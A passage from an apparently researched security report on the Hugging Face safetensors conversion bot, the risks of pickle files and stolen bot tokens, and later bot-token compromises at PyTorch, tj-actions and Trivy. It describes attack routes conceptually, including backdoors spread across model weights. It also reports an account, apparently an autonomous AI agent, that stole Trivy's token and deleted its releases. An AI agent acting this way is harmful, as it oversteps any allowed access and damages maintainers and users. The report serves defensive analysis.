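Any user could have submitted a malicious public model to the conversion service, perhaps without knowing what it contained. If the file had the right name and format, its code would have run in the same environment as the bot's token. The model's author could therefore have gained control of the service without planning to attack it.

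This is not known to have happened. HiddenLayer wrote that it had detected no sign of compromise in one popular Google model that had accepted a file from the bot, but did not explain how it had checked. A clean result for one model is weak evidence about the rest, especially if an attacker had altered only a few. The lack of reports from owners is also weak evidence, because most would have had no reason to compare the converted numbers with the originals.

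HiddenLayer advised owners to check their repositories for tampering. If the original PyTorch file is still available, an owner can load it in an isolated environment and compare its weights with those in the safetensors file. This could reveal altered weights, but not whether someone had stolen a token. Hugging Face was better placed to investigate token theft, because it could look for actions by SFconvertbot that did not come from the conversion service. It has not published the results of any such search.

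### HiddenLayer's commercial interest

HiddenLayer sells software that protects AI models, so it benefits when companies worry about malicious models. Its press release ends by promoting its platform. HiddenLayer lists M12, Microsoft's venture fund, among its investors, and the researchers named Microsoft as one of the companies whose repositories might be at risk.

This is a reason to be cautious about the company's language, particularly its suggestion that someone else might already have users' tokens. It is a weaker reason to doubt the live tests, because Hugging Face could have checked them against the pull request and its own server records, and it has not publicly disputed them. Much of the reasoning also relies on code that anyone can read.

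HiddenLayer's commercial interest is most relevant to its researchers' advice to scan models for malicious content before using them. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files, but the mid-2023 conversion script did not check the results before loading a model. A better scanner would have made no difference to the service unless Hugging Face had also changed the script to act on its results. Scanners can also miss malicious content, and the slides by Janus and colleagues include a section on evading them.

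HiddenLayer also recommended against running arbitrary code, even inside a container, in the same application that performs an important service for the community.

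## What a stolen bot identity could have reached

Someone who stole SFconvertbot's token could have sent a pull request to almost any public repository on the hub. A proposed file has no effect until a person or program uses it, so the damage would have depended on how many owners merged the attacker's files and how much software loaded them without waiting for an owner to merge them. An attacker who controlled the conversion service could also have collected the tokens users gave it and used them to open private repositories.

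### HiddenLayer's figures

HiddenLayer cited several large numbers from early 2024 to show the scale of the problem, but none of them is a count of the models an attacker could have changed.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer did not define a contribution, but most were probably pull requests, since Casey and colleagues later collected a similar number of pull request addresses, 43,596, from the bot's activity page. The figure includes proposals that owners ignored or closed, so it indicates how widely the bot had operated but not how often owners accepted its work. An unlabelled counter on the bot's profile, Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot*, had reached 51,307 by June 2026. The profile lists no public models or datasets of its own.

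HiddenLayer also mentioned 905 models from Google and Microsoft, which is the total the two companies had on the hub. Both had accepted the bot's changes in some of their repositories, but HiddenLayer did not say how many, and a reader could mistake all 905 for models at risk.

The largest figure is 16,342,855 monthly downloads. HiddenLayer took the ten most downloaded models from each company, kept those that had merged a file from the bot, and added up their downloads over the previous month. It did not report how many of the 20 models it kept. One Google image model had 3,836,972 downloads that month, equal to almost a quarter of the total.

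The download total doesn't measure the number of people using the models, since an automated system may fetch the same model many times a day. It also covers only models whose owners had already merged a conversion, so it is a reasonable guide to how far the damage could have spread if someone had compromised the service before those merges. It is less useful for estimating what a thief could have done in February 2024, because the same owners would have had to accept a second proposal.

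HiddenLayer treated the merge in Google's repository as a sign that even the largest organizations trusted the bot. It pointed out that another pull request there, which proposed changing the model's description, was rejected. But HiddenLayer did not identify who accepted the bot's file, and that person may not have worked for Google. Casey and colleagues found that one person added safetensors files to GPT-2 and to a Facebook model six days after the format's release. This person belonged to both organizations' groups on the hub and had contributed to the safetensors project. So people involved with the format could have write permission in repositories under another company's name.

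### How many owners merged

Casey and colleagues checked what had happened to the conversion service's pull requests by the second half of 2024. The numbers below are their percentages multiplied by their total of 43,596. The share of closed pull requests is what remains after subtracting the other shares.

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 83.5% | 36,400 |
| Merged | 13.9% | 6,060 |
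| Closed without a merge | 2.6% | 1,130 |

The pull requests went to 35,094 repositories, about 3.5 percent of the 996,939 models on the hub in August 2024.

The total is doubtful. The researchers' program collected 43,596 addresses from the bot's activity page, and they retrieved 43,248 pull requests from these. They then added 8,333 older pull requests from Hugging Face's public dataset and removed duplicates, pages that would not load, and the bot's activity in Hugging Face's own repositories. They report a final total of 43,596, the same as the number of addresses they started with, so one of the two figures is probably a copying mistake.

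The mistake has little effect on the estimate of merges, because either way owners accepted several thousand files from the service. At a merge rate of 13.9 percent, 43,248 pull requests would mean about 6,010 merges. If the two collections had no overlap and the researchers had removed nothing, there would be 51,581 pull requests and about 7,170 merges.

Owners probably left most of the pull requests open out of neglect more than distrust. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers either did not trust the tool or did not want to use it. But many models on a public hub have owners who no longer maintain them, and the bot's standard message included the line "Feel free to ignore this PR." Owners can also still merge an open pull request years later, so leaving it open is not a refusal.

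### Would owners have merged a thief's proposals at the same rate?

An attacker who sent 1,000 malicious pull requests would have had 139 merged at the bot's average success rate, though there are good reasons to expect fewer.

SFconvertbot's average acceptance rate is an imperfect guide to how often owners would have accepted a thief's pull requests, mainly because some owners had asked for the conversion themselves. An owner who has just typed a model's name into the web form expects a pull request and is likely to accept it, whereas a thief's would have arrived unannounced. The bot is listed as the author whether or not the owner asked, so the average mixes requested and unrequested pull requests. It is a better guide to HiddenLayer's other attack, in which the attacker alters models that people submit for conversion, because some of the owners would then be expecting the result.

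The merge rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. The overall rate was 13.9 percent, so pull requests from 2024 can make up only about 7 percent of the total, or roughly 2,900, leaving aside the first conversions in late 2022. Hugging Face appears to have started many conversions itself in 2023, which would have sent thousands of proposals to owners who had not asked for one. If owners requested a larger share of the conversions in 2024, that could explain much of the increase.

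Delays would also have hindered the thief. Some owners take weeks or months to respond to pull requests, and Hugging Face could have revoked the token as soon as somebody reported the attack. But revoking the token would not have withdrawn the pull requests already sent, so the company would also have had to find and close them.

Casey and colleagues report a far higher merge rate, 93 percent, for pull requests "made by Hugging Face staff". Developers outside the company left 84.3 percent open. The researchers do not define the staff group. Read literally, it can include only pull requests that employees opened under their own names, because the bot opened the later ones. But the chart's caption refers to "different repositories", so the group may instead be repositories that employees control.

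On either reading, the staff group is small. Of the pull requests outside it, 84.3 percent were open, compared with 83.5 percent overall, so the group can account for only about 1 percent of the total, or some 400 pull requests. Without them, the merge rate would still be about 13 percent. Employees may trust the tool, as Casey and colleagues conclude, but an employee who converts a model in order to merge the result provides little evidence about how a stranger would treat an unexpected pull request.

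### Acceptance among maintained models

An average can understate the risk to the repositories an attacker would care about most. Casey and colleagues also examined 1,032 repositories that predated the release of safetensors and were modified in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7 percent of which were merges of the conversion service's pull requests. These merges took place in about 399 repositories, or 39 percent of the sample, which is almost three times the average rate for pull requests.

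Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the sample. Merging a conversion in 2024 counts as modifying the repository that year, so the merge itself could have brought a neglected model into the sample. Still, it makes sense that people who were maintaining an older model accepted the bot's file more often than people who had abandoned theirs. Maintained models are also more likely to have users.

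Conversions in the same data peaked on March 27, 2024, five weeks after HiddenLayer's publication, when the researchers counted 131, nearly a third of the merges in the sample. They guess that the peak came after Hugging Face released a safer version of the tool. So many merges on one day suggest that one person, or a few people, worked through a list of repositories they had permission to change. A thief who convinced such a person would have gained many repositories at once.

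### Why an owner cannot review the new weights

A programmer can review a proposed change to ordinary code by reading the lines that differ and asking what each one does, but a conversion adds a whole new file of numbers. Reading GPT-2's 137 million numbers at one per second, without a break, would take a person more than four years.

Even if reviewers read a model's weights, they could not judge any single weight as safe or dangerous, because its effect depends on the other weights. An attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes, each of which leaves an ordinary-looking number.

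An owner can use a program to compare the new file with the original PyTorch file, which Casey and colleagues found was still in 394 of the roughly 399 repositories. But the service drops duplicate tensor names, so a simple comparison can report missing tensors even when nobody has tampered with the conversion.

Trying out the new model is much easier, and some owners did so. Casey and colleagues read all the pull requests with at least two comments from people. There were only 27, fewer than one in 1,600, although other owners may have tested the files without writing about it. Commenters were often concerned about whether the converted file worked. Trying out the model can reveal a corrupt file or noticeably worse performance, but it is unlikely to reveal a well-made backdoor.

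Legitimate conversions also went wrong often enough that an owner who noticed odd results after merging a malicious file could reasonably have blamed a bug. In one discussion, a developer complained that the converted file produced the output of the normal model instead of the refined one. The service's discussion board on Hugging Face had a thread called "Converting LLaMa 2 bin files to safetensors changes the output" and another about a pull request with a missing weight.

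In another discussion, a developer questioned the point of safetensors. Hugging Face's staff answered that an attacker who compromised "anyone with write credentials in your company" could modify the weight files for everyone using the company's models. The argument also applied to the bot, because a thief with its token needed only to persuade someone with those credentials to merge a file.

Once an owner had merged the file, transformers would have loaded it instead of the original. According to Hugging Face's notes for version 4.35.0, the library has preferred such files by default since version 4.30.0, released in 2023. Only people whose programs specified an older version of the model would have kept the original.

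### Automatic conversion in transformers

The owner's decision made no difference for some users, because the transformers library could find or request a conversion and load it before anyone merged it. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, change number 27571, describes this behavior. The library uses an existing pull request only if it has the conversion service's standard title and builds directly on the latest main version, so a conversion of an outdated model does not qualify. The change excludes gated repositories, where users need the owner's permission to download the model.

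The feature was probably live when HiddenLayer published its research. Based on its number, the change was made in November 2023, after Transformers 4.35.0 came out early that month. It is not in the list of changes for version 4.37.0, of January 22, 2024, so it probably shipped in version 4.36.0, which Hugging Face released in December 2023.

Automatic loading made the ignored pull requests matter more, because a thief who controlled the bot's account could in principle have reached users through models whose owners had been inactive for years.

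The group was limited, though, because the feature originally applied only to programs that explicitly required safetensors. A program with the default settings would have loaded the owner's PyTorch file instead. The people at risk would still have been protected from files that run code, because they had asked for the safer format.

An attacker also could not use this route to reach models that already had safetensors weights in the main version. These included the several thousand repositories whose owners had merged a conversion, as well as newer models published in safetensors from the start. Since version 4.35.0, transformers has saved models in that format by default, so the number of new models that need converting should have fallen.

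### Checking the author's name

Hugging Face's developers saw that a stranger might imitate one of the bot's pull requests. So for public models, the library's code compares the pull request author's name with the official bot's before it accepts an existing pull request. According to a comment in the code, this check is meant to prevent security breaches.

This precaution is sensible against an ordinary account, but it does not protect against a stolen token, because the library cannot detect who is using the bot's account.

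An earlier version of the check also misspelled the bot's name, looking for an author called "SFConvertBot" instead of "SFconvertbot". Python's string comparison is case-sensitive, so the check failed even for the bot's genuine pull requests, and the library sent the service requests to convert models that already had a conversion. The mistake probably dates from the feature's first release, so the library would not have recognized the official bot in February 2024. Hugging Face's developers later corrected the spelling.

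Recent versions of transformers still contain the feature, with the corrected name. They skip the name check for private models because the service opens those pull requests with the user's own token, so the pull requests carry the user's name. If the library cannot obtain a conversion, it normally stops with an error, but the developers have added a setting that lets the program continue.

By mid-2024, the transformers library seems to have been looking for missing safetensors files in more situations. A user wrote on the service's discussion board that version 4.40.0 could no longer load a model offline if it had no safetensors file. This suggests that the library now contacted the hub even when a user wanted only the old file. But requesting a conversion is less risky for the user than loading the result, and the complaint is not evidence that ordinary users were receiving unmerged weights.

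### Widgets on model pages

According to the bot's standard message, the widgets on model pages ran the converted file even before a merge, "making sure the file actually works". The company wanted owners to see that a converted model worked in real use before they accepted it.

If the widgets worked as the message described, a malicious proposal could have changed what visitors saw on a model's official page. The harm to each visitor would have been smaller than with a merged file, because the model ran on a server, the visitor downloaded no weights, and the effect ended once the widget stopped using the attacker's file. A backdoor would have been of little use there, because visitors would have had to enter the input that triggered it. An attacker who wanted to embarrass a model's owner could instead have made the answers worse or offensive.

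Hugging Face's message does not explain how the widgets selected a pull request or whether they checked its author, so it is unclear whether the bot's name gave a thief any advantage on this route. The widgets might have treated a pull request from an ordinary account the same way, or they might have accepted only files from the official service.

The message is also out of date. It was still in the service's code in March 2026, but Hugging Face's *Widgets* now describes a different system in which outside companies called Inference Providers run the models. A widget appears only if at least one provider hosts the model, and the providers decide which models to run. Whether an unmerged file could still reach a widget would depend on how each provider obtains the model's weights.

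### Tokens for private repositories

The remaining route was to steal the tokens that people gave the service to convert private models, which did not depend on anyone accepting a file from the bot. If an employee had entered a token with broad access, the attacker could have reached a company's unreleased models and the data used to build them.

The number of people who took this risk is unknown. Outsiders cannot see pull requests in private repositories, and the service opened them under the users' own names, so the count by Casey and colleagues would have missed them. The number was probably falling, because the web form no longer asked for a token when the model was public.

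Some users may have given the conversion service a token without visiting its web form. Recent versions of transformers include a token in the conversion request if the program loading the model has supplied one, even for public models. HiddenLayer considered only people who used the form. If the library already worked this way in February 2024, more people were at risk than its researchers described.

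This route could have caused the most serious harm to an individual company, because stolen private data cannot be made secret again. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the theft of the bot's token, because HiddenLayer tested the necessary lasting change only in a replica. It also depended little on the bot's reputation, since users trusted the web page or the library with their tokens, and an attacker who controlled the service did not need to impersonate anyone.

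### What the name added to an ordinary account

Anyone with a free account could have copied the title and message of the bot's pull requests and attached a malicious safetensors file. The stolen token's value to an attacker depends on how many more people would have used that file because it came from SFconvertbot.

The bot's name probably mattered most to owners deciding whether to merge. They could not judge the weights by looking at them, so the sender's identity was one of the few things they could rely on. A merge would also have reached the most people, because everyone who loaded the main version would have received the new weights, even if they had never heard of the conversion service. The transformers library later made the name a formal condition for using an existing pull request, but that feature served fewer people, and the spelling mistake probably kept the condition from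 working as intended in February 2024.

Nobody has measured how much more likely owners are to merge a conversion from the official bot than one from an unknown account. That would require sending owners the same conversions from both and comparing how many they merged. Casey and colleagues counted only pull requests from the conversion service. HiddenLayer's comparison covers only one Google repository. The proposal rejected there was an edit to the model's description and may simply have been a bad one.

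The attack could have done harm even with a low success rate. If owners had accepted a thief's unexpected pull requests at a tenth of the average rate, about 14 out of 1,000 would have succeeded. Hardly anyone would have noticed if those were all for obscure models, but a single merge in a repository like Google's image model would have put the attacker's weights in the main version of a model with 3.8 million downloads a month.

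## 2024 to 2026: how the conversion service was repaired

Hugging Face repaired the conversion service by changing one line of its script so that PyTorch files load in weights-only mode, which is meant to stop them from running code. The company does not appear to have announced the change, but probably made it between February and June 2024. Much of the service still works as it did when HiddenLayer attacked it, and the bot's token is still in the process that opens strangers' files.

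### When Hugging Face changed the loading call

An early copy of the script on Hugging Face calls torch.load without restriction. The March 2026 version there makes the same call with weights-only loading turned on. HiddenLayer saw the unrestricted call in early 2024, so the change came after that.

A user's duplicate of the Space, hosted on Hugging Face in June 2024, is the best evidence that the official script had the setting by then. The duplicate's loading line is identical to the official one from 2026. The user could have added the setting independently, since anyone who duplicates a Space can edit the copy, but it more likely came with the rest of the script.

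The Space's history doesn't show when the service was repaired. A list of its early changes on Hugging Face consists mostly of entries titled "Update convert.py", with no reasons given. Hugging Face also shows that a user called muhtasham proposed another change with that title in February 2024. By about mid-2024, the proposal was no longer among the open threads on the service's discussion board, so someone had merged or closed it. That change may have been the repair, but its title doesn't show what it did.

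The peak of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, may point to a more exact date for the repair. Casey and colleagues hypothesize that the peak followed the repaired release, but they had no concrete evidence. The date fits the period between February and June. However, a safer script would not by itself make owners merge files, and owners who had not heard of the repair had no reason to act on that particular day.

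Hugging Face adopted weights-only loading in the hosted conversion service about nine months to a year after Trail of Bits recommended it in a May 2023 report.

### How weights-only loading works

Python's ordinary pickle reader will import and call any function named in the file. With weights-only loading, PyTorch uses its own, more limited reader, which carries out the simple instructions that build numbers, text and lists. When an instruction refers to a function or type by name, the reader checks the name against a list of those that saved weights normally need, such as the functions that assemble tensors, and stops with an error if the name is not there. *Free Hugs*, an article by the software security company Checkmarx, describes the list as very small.

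The restricted reader would have rejected HiddenLayer's first test model, which printed "hi", on reaching the name of the function that runs text as code. The conversion service would then have shown an error instead of opening a pull request.

Some harmless files also fail to load. If a developer saves a custom Python object along with the weights, loading the file may require a type that is not on the list of allowed types. PyTorch lets programmers add types they trust, but Hugging Face's script adds none, which is sensible for a service that accepts files from anyone.

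The setting also makes the script's other checks more useful. In 2024, a malicious file could replace the size check because the file's code ran first. If the file cannot run code, the size check and the tensor comparison run as Hugging Face wrote them.

However, the June 2024 duplicate and the March 2026 script no longer compare the outputs of the old and new models. The remaining comparison covers only the tensors that the script keeps, so it would not detect a missing one. The size check would not detect it either, since it rejects only files that are too large. Hugging Face gave no reason for removing the output comparison. One benefit is that the script no longer has to load the old model a second time.

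### The 2025 flaw in weights-only loading

Weights-only loading still follows instructions from an untrusted file, although it allows fewer of them. Its safety depends on PyTorch's developers writing the loader correctly and allowing only functions that are safe with any arguments the file supplies.

In April 2025, a flaw in PyTorch's restriction became public. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that a model file could run code even with weights-only loading turned on. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10, which is in the critical range.

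The person who found the flaw explained in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that it was so serious because PyTorch's own security documentation treated weights-only loading as safe, so developers used it to protect against malicious files. Hugging Face's conversion service did the same.

PyTorch released version 2.6.0 in January 2025. If Hugging Face adopted weights-only loading by June 2024, the service relied on it for at least seven months while every available version of PyTorch had the flaw. An attacker who discovered the flaw during that time could have again run code in the same environment as the bot's token. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

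Version 2.6.0 also made weights-only loading the default. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's developers called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited an attack by an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. PyTorch had warned users about the change since version 2.4. The new default protects people whose programs call torch.load without choosing a setting, but it did not affect the conversion script, which already used weights-only loading.

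### Which version of PyTorch the service uses

A 2022 list of the Space's required software specifies PyTorch 1.12.0. Hugging Face must have moved to a newer version since, because PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in 1.13.

The version of PyTorch in use today is unclear. The file dates on Hugging Face indicate that the company last changed the list in about early 2023. If the list names an exact version of PyTorch, that version is older than 2.6.0 and has the 2025 flaw. If it names PyTorch without a version, the service uses whichever version was current when Hugging Face last rebuilt the container. A rebuild after January 2025 would normally have installed a version without the flaw.

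The difference matters because weights-only loading is the service's main known protection. Hugging Face could settle the question by publishing the version number.

### The script's other copy

Hugging Face kept a second copy of the script in the safetensors project on GitHub, for people who wanted to convert models on their own computers. It did not immediately apply the Space's repair to this copy. Checkmarx examined the copy sometime after August 2024 and found that it still loaded files without restriction. When Checkmarx's researchers gave the script a model containing a harmless command, the command ran.

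The confirmation prompt that Hugging Face added after the 2023 audit was still there, and so was the option to skip it. Checkmarx pointed out that an attacker could hide this option in a model's instructions. Many users copy commands from a model's description without checking each part, so they might never see the prompt. Checkmarx advised readers to review a conversion tool before trusting it to make a suspicious model safe.

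According to an October 2025 copy of the documentation on Hugging Face, the script users could run locally was the one the Space was running. This was misleading while only the Space had the restriction, because a reader who knew the service had been repaired could have assumed the local script was equally safe.

The two copies differed partly because some Hugging Face developers did not know there were two. In September 2025, Cyrilvallez (2025) proposed bringing a recent change from the Space into the GitHub copy, and said they had thought the script existed only on the Space. Another participant suggested including the script in the safetensors package. Narsil objected that the script had known gaps and contained choices that did not work in general.

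People who run an old copy of the script with PyTorch 2.6 or later get weights-only loading by default. With an older version of PyTorch, a call that does not request weights-only loading remains dangerous.

### Checking who opened an existing pull request

The March 2026 script has another change that the June 2024 duplicate lacks. Before converting a model, the script looks for an existing pull request with the service's standard title. It used to stop if anyone had opened one, but now it stops at this point only if SFconvertbot opened it.

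The old behavior conflicted with the transformers library, which accepts only the official bot's pull requests for public models. If a stranger had opened a similar pull request, the library would skip it and request a conversion from the service, but the service would not run one because that pull request existed.

Hugging Face probably made this change in 2025. Cyrilvallez connected that year's update of the Space's script to two items in the transformers project, so the update seems to have been meant to make the script work with transformers.

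The new rule is incomplete because the script's second check for a pull request doesn't take the author into account. The script runs this check after converting the files, in case someone else requested the same conversion in the meantime. The code would therefore ignore the stranger's pull request at first, convert the files, and then fail to submit them because of that same pull request. This is more a nuisance than a danger, because the library still won't load the stranger's file.

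Like the library's own check, this one does not protect against a stolen token, because the script would treat a thief's pull request as an earlier conversion and leave it in place.

### The token is still in the same process

In March 2026, the web application's code on Hugging Face still kept the bot's token in the same process that opens strangers' files, as it had when HiddenLayer attacked the service.

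The application also still keeps running between conversions instead of starting a new container for each model. The script deletes the folder that held the model's files after each conversion, but this would not undo a change that malicious code had made to the running program. Hugging Face may restart the container on a schedule, but there is no public evidence of this.

There is no public evidence that Hugging Face has limited which outside addresses the service can contact since HiddenLayer's test file reached one in 2024. The application's code does not restrict this traffic, although the company could have added a restriction elsewhere in its systems. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face replaced the bot's token after HiddenLayer's report or reduced its permissions.

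As far as the public code shows, another flaw in PyTorch's restricted reader could therefore put an attacker in much the same position as in February 2024. Separating the program that reads files from the program that holds the token would remove this dependence on the reader.

Weights-only loading was still a large improvement. An attacker now needs a flaw in PyTorch that its developers have not found or that Hugging Face has not yet patched, whereas in early 2024 a technique that Python's documentation warned about was enough.

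The service was still running in March 2026, but it seems much less busy than before. An unlabelled number on the bot's Hugging Face profile was 51,307 in June 2026. If it measures the same thing as HiddenLayer's count of 42,657 contributions, the bot made 8,650 more contributions in about 28 months, or roughly 310 a month. It had averaged almost 3,900 a month between March 2023 and February 2024.

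### Old conversions stay in place

Based on the same numbers, the bot appears to have done about 83 percent of its work before HiddenLayer published its research, while the script still loaded files without restriction. The repair protects new conversions but does not check or replace files from those earlier conversions.

The repaired service still skips any model that already has a safetensors file or an earlier pull request from the bot that builds on the latest main version. So if someone had tampered with a conversion in 2023 and the owner had not changed the model since, a new request would lead back to the old pull request. The transformers library could still find and load the tampered file in that pull request for users who require safetensors.

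The script counts closed pull requests as well as open ones, so closing the old one does not allow a new conversion. A user called rwightman asked on Hugging Face's discussion board for this to change, but the March 2026 script still had the rule. The command-line version has an option to convert a model anyway, but the web form does not use it.

An owner who wants a fresh conversion can delete the old safetensors file from the main version and submit the model again. If the old pull request was never merged, any new change to the main version also allows a fresh conversion, because the pull request no longer builds on the latest version.

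### What an audit would need

An audit of past conversions would start with a list of them. Most are on the bot's public activity page, which Casey and colleagues used for their count. That page should also show any pull requests made with a stolen token, since they would carry the bot's name. Hugging Face's old public log covers conversions up to April 2023, and the company had not resumed it by March 2026.

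The auditors would then need the original PyTorch file for each conversion. Most owners who merged a conversion kept the original, but some may have updated it since, and comparing the conversion with the updated file would wrongly suggest tampering.

The converted files do not solve this problem. In 2023, Ed complained about outdated conversions, and someone replied that with several model files in a repository, there was no clear way to know where things came from. Ed suggested recording a hash of the original, but the March 2026 script still does not do so.

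The repository's history can usually fill this gap. Every saved change on the hub refers to the version before it, so an auditor can find the version the bot based its pull request on and download the PyTorch file from there. When nielsr, a Hugging Face employee, merged one of the bot's conversions, the hub recorded the previous version, the bot's original change, and the new file's size and hash. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a downloaded copy is the same file nielsr merged, but not to check whether the weights were right.

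To check the weights, the auditor has to load the original in an isolated environment, with weights-only loading and no credentials, and compare it with the converted file one tensor at a time. Newer conversions make this easier because they list the duplicate names that the script dropped and the name it kept for each. The early script saved no such list, so the auditor has to work out whether a tensor missing from its files is a harmless duplicate or a real loss.

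The amount of data is manageable for a company that already stores it. The file that nielsr merged is 709 megabytes. If every original and converted file were that size, checking all 43,596 pull requests would mean reading about 62 terabytes. Checking only the roughly 6,000 merged ones would mean reading less than 9 terabytes, which an outside research group could also handle. Some mismatches would come from ordinary conversion bugs, so people would have to examine each one.

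Only Hugging Face could extend the audit to private models and search its own records for signs of a stolen token.

There is no public sign that anyone has carried out such an audit. None appears in the threads open on the service's discussion board in mid-2024, or in Casey and colleagues' 2025 discussion of HiddenLayer's research. HiddenLayer advised owners to investigate their repositories themselves, which leaves out the many models whose owners are no longer active.

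## 2024 to 2026: bot accounts compromised on software platforms

There is no public evidence that anyone stole SFconvertbot's token, but outsiders have obtained the tokens of other bot accounts on GitHub. Two researchers did this at PyTorch and published their work in January 2024. Attackers did it at the open-source project tj-actions in 2025 and at the security company Aqua Security in 2026. These cases show what can happen beyond the point where HiddenLayer stopped.

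All three involve GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening a pull request. The owner lists the steps in a file called a workflow, and a machine called a runner carries them out. Some steps need tokens, for example to publish a new version of the software, and the runner holds those tokens while it works. Owners can also use ready-made steps, called actions, from other projects.

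Most people choose the version of an action by its tag, a label such as v45 that points to one saved state of the code. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can normally move the tag to different code. Every workflow that uses the tag then runs the new code the next time it starts, without its owner's approval. As far as is publicly known, SFconvertbot could not change other people's models without the owners' approval.

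### PyTorch: from a corrected typo to 93 repositories

Adnan Khan and John Stawinski broke into PyTorch's build system in the summer of 2023. PyTorch ran some of its tests on its own machines, which stayed on between jobs. GitHub advises public projects against using their own machines for this, because a stranger's pull request can contain code that the tests will run. PyTorch's settings required approval only for people who had never contributed, so the researchers first became contributors by correcting a typo in a documentation file.

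Khan and Stawinski then opened a pull request that installed remote-control software on three of the machines PyTorch was using. The software kept working after the job ended. HiddenLayer later tested this kind of persistence, but only in a replica of the conversion service.

The researchers waited for one of PyTorch's routine jobs to run on a machine they controlled. The job carried a token that GitHub issues for a single job and cancels when the job ends. The researchers used this token to start another workflow, which contained code they had added and had access to the tokens of two PyTorch bots. The job token's short life did not protect PyTorch, because the researchers needed it only long enough to reach the bots' tokens, which lasted longer.

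The two bot tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, many of them private, and administrator rights over several. PyTorch had rules protecting its main version, but the researchers worked out that bots could satisfy them. One of the two bots could propose a change, the other could approve it, and a third bot would merge it on request. The researchers did not try this, but older pull requests in the project indicated that it would work. A talk summary from the security firm Praetorian lists adding code to the main version among the things the researchers could do.

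They also took keys to cloud storage that held PyTorch releases and confirmed that they could upload files there. They did not know who downloaded releases from that storage. Their only change to a published release was adding Stawinski's name to its title.

The researchers had deleted the logs of their first jobs, and there is no sign that PyTorch noticed the break-in before they reported it on August 9, 2023, to Meta, which ran the reward program. Meta said in October that it considered the problem solved, but the researchers disagreed. Meta paid them $5,500 in December. Earlier in 2023, another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's machines and received $10,000. As with the audit of safetensors, this warning about strangers' code had not led to a thorough repair.

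### tj-actions: a token stolen through a borrowed step

The tj-actions project publishes changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a pull request has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025, according to a security advisory on ecosyste.ms (2025). On March 14, an attacker added malicious code to the action and moved its version tags to that code. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Action Supply Chain Attack Exposes CI/CD Secrets* (2025) reports that the attacker did this at 16:00 UTC, using a token that belonged to the project's bot.

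The token seems to have leaked through a chain of other projects. Unit 42 (2025), a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack back to November 2024 and to SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in code. The attackers exploited a SpotBugs workflow and moved from there to the reviewdog project, where they altered an action. A second tj-actions tool used that action, and the changed-files workflow used that tool. When the workflow ran, it exposed its secrets, including the bot's token.

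Unit 42 notes that Khan, one of the two PyTorch researchers, proposed the last part of this chain as a hypothesis. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described the reviewdog compromise as a potential cause in its alert on the attack (2025). If this account is right, the maintainers of changed-files lost the token without accepting a malicious change themselves, because their workflow ran somebody else's code while the token was accessible.

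The malicious code searched the runner's memory for secrets, including cloud access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys, and printed them in the workflow's log. Anyone could read the log if the repository was public. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes the security firm Wiz, which had seen no secrets sent to a server controlled by the attacker. The attacker would have had to collect them from the logs.

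Although 23,000 repositories used the action, BeyondMachines (2025) reports confirmed leaks in only dozens of them. Some workflows would not have run during the attack, and others had few secrets to leak.

StepSecurity, which sells software for monitoring workflows, was the first to report the attack. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 UTC on March 15, 22 hours after the malicious change, and restored a clean copy eight hours later. A GitHub spokesperson told The Record that the company had suspended the accounts as a precaution. The project's maintainers, quoted by the journalist Paganini, had stored the bot's token as a workflow secret. They revoked it and announced they would stop using personal access tokens in all their projects.

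### Trivy: the first theft, in February 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. Developers often run it inside their workflows, where a malicious version could gain access to their secrets.

According to Robert, Trivy's repository had contained a dangerous workflow since October 2025. Whenever an outsider opened a pull request, the workflow ran code from that request with the repository's own permissions. The security company BoostSecurity found the weakness in an automated scan on November 29, according to its *MegaGame10418* (2026), which does not say whether the company warned Aqua Security.

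On February 27, 2026, an account called MegaGame10418 opened a pull request, added code that searched the runner's memory for secrets, and closed the pull request, all within 61 seconds. The workflow started without anyone at Aqua Security having to review or merge the code, and closing the pull request did not stop it. BoostSecurity thinks the attacker most likely received the token within the next nine minutes.

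The token belonged to aqua-bot, Aqua Security's service account. In *20 Days Later*, an analysis for BoostSecurity, Proulx (2026) found at least 33 workflows across the company's repositories that used the token. Proulx concluded from the token's name and the attacker's later actions that the token probably gave write access to the whole organization.

The next day, an account called hackerbot-claw triggered the same workflow. The account, which describes itself as an autonomous security research agent running on an AI model, had been attacking several other projects. Sharma (2026), in the StepSecurity report *hackerbot-claw*, attributes the token theft to this second run. Trivy's maintainers believe the two accounts probably belonged to the same attacker, so the disagreement is mainly about when the theft happened.

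Nineteen minutes after the second run, the attacker used the token to put a mocking message on the repository's front page without opening a pull request. On March 1, the attacker deleted years of published releases, made the repository private and left an empty one in its place. Someone also uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace for code editor extensions under Trivy's name.

### How the attacker kept access

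Aqua Security replaced its credentials after the February attack but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), a database entry last changed in October 2026, still gives this only as a possible explanation.

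Proulx first reported that Aqua Security had never replaced aqua-bot's token, but corrected this after Khan noticed that automated jobs that depended on the token had failed six times in a row from the morning of February 28, then worked again on the evening of March 1. This suggests that someone revoked the old token and later supplied a new one.

Robert dates the deletion of Trivy's releases to 00:14 UTC on March 1, about 18 hours after the jobs began to fail. If both times are right, the attacker was using another credential by then. This would fit Aqua Security's later conclusion that its first response was incomplete, although the jobs could have failed for another reason.

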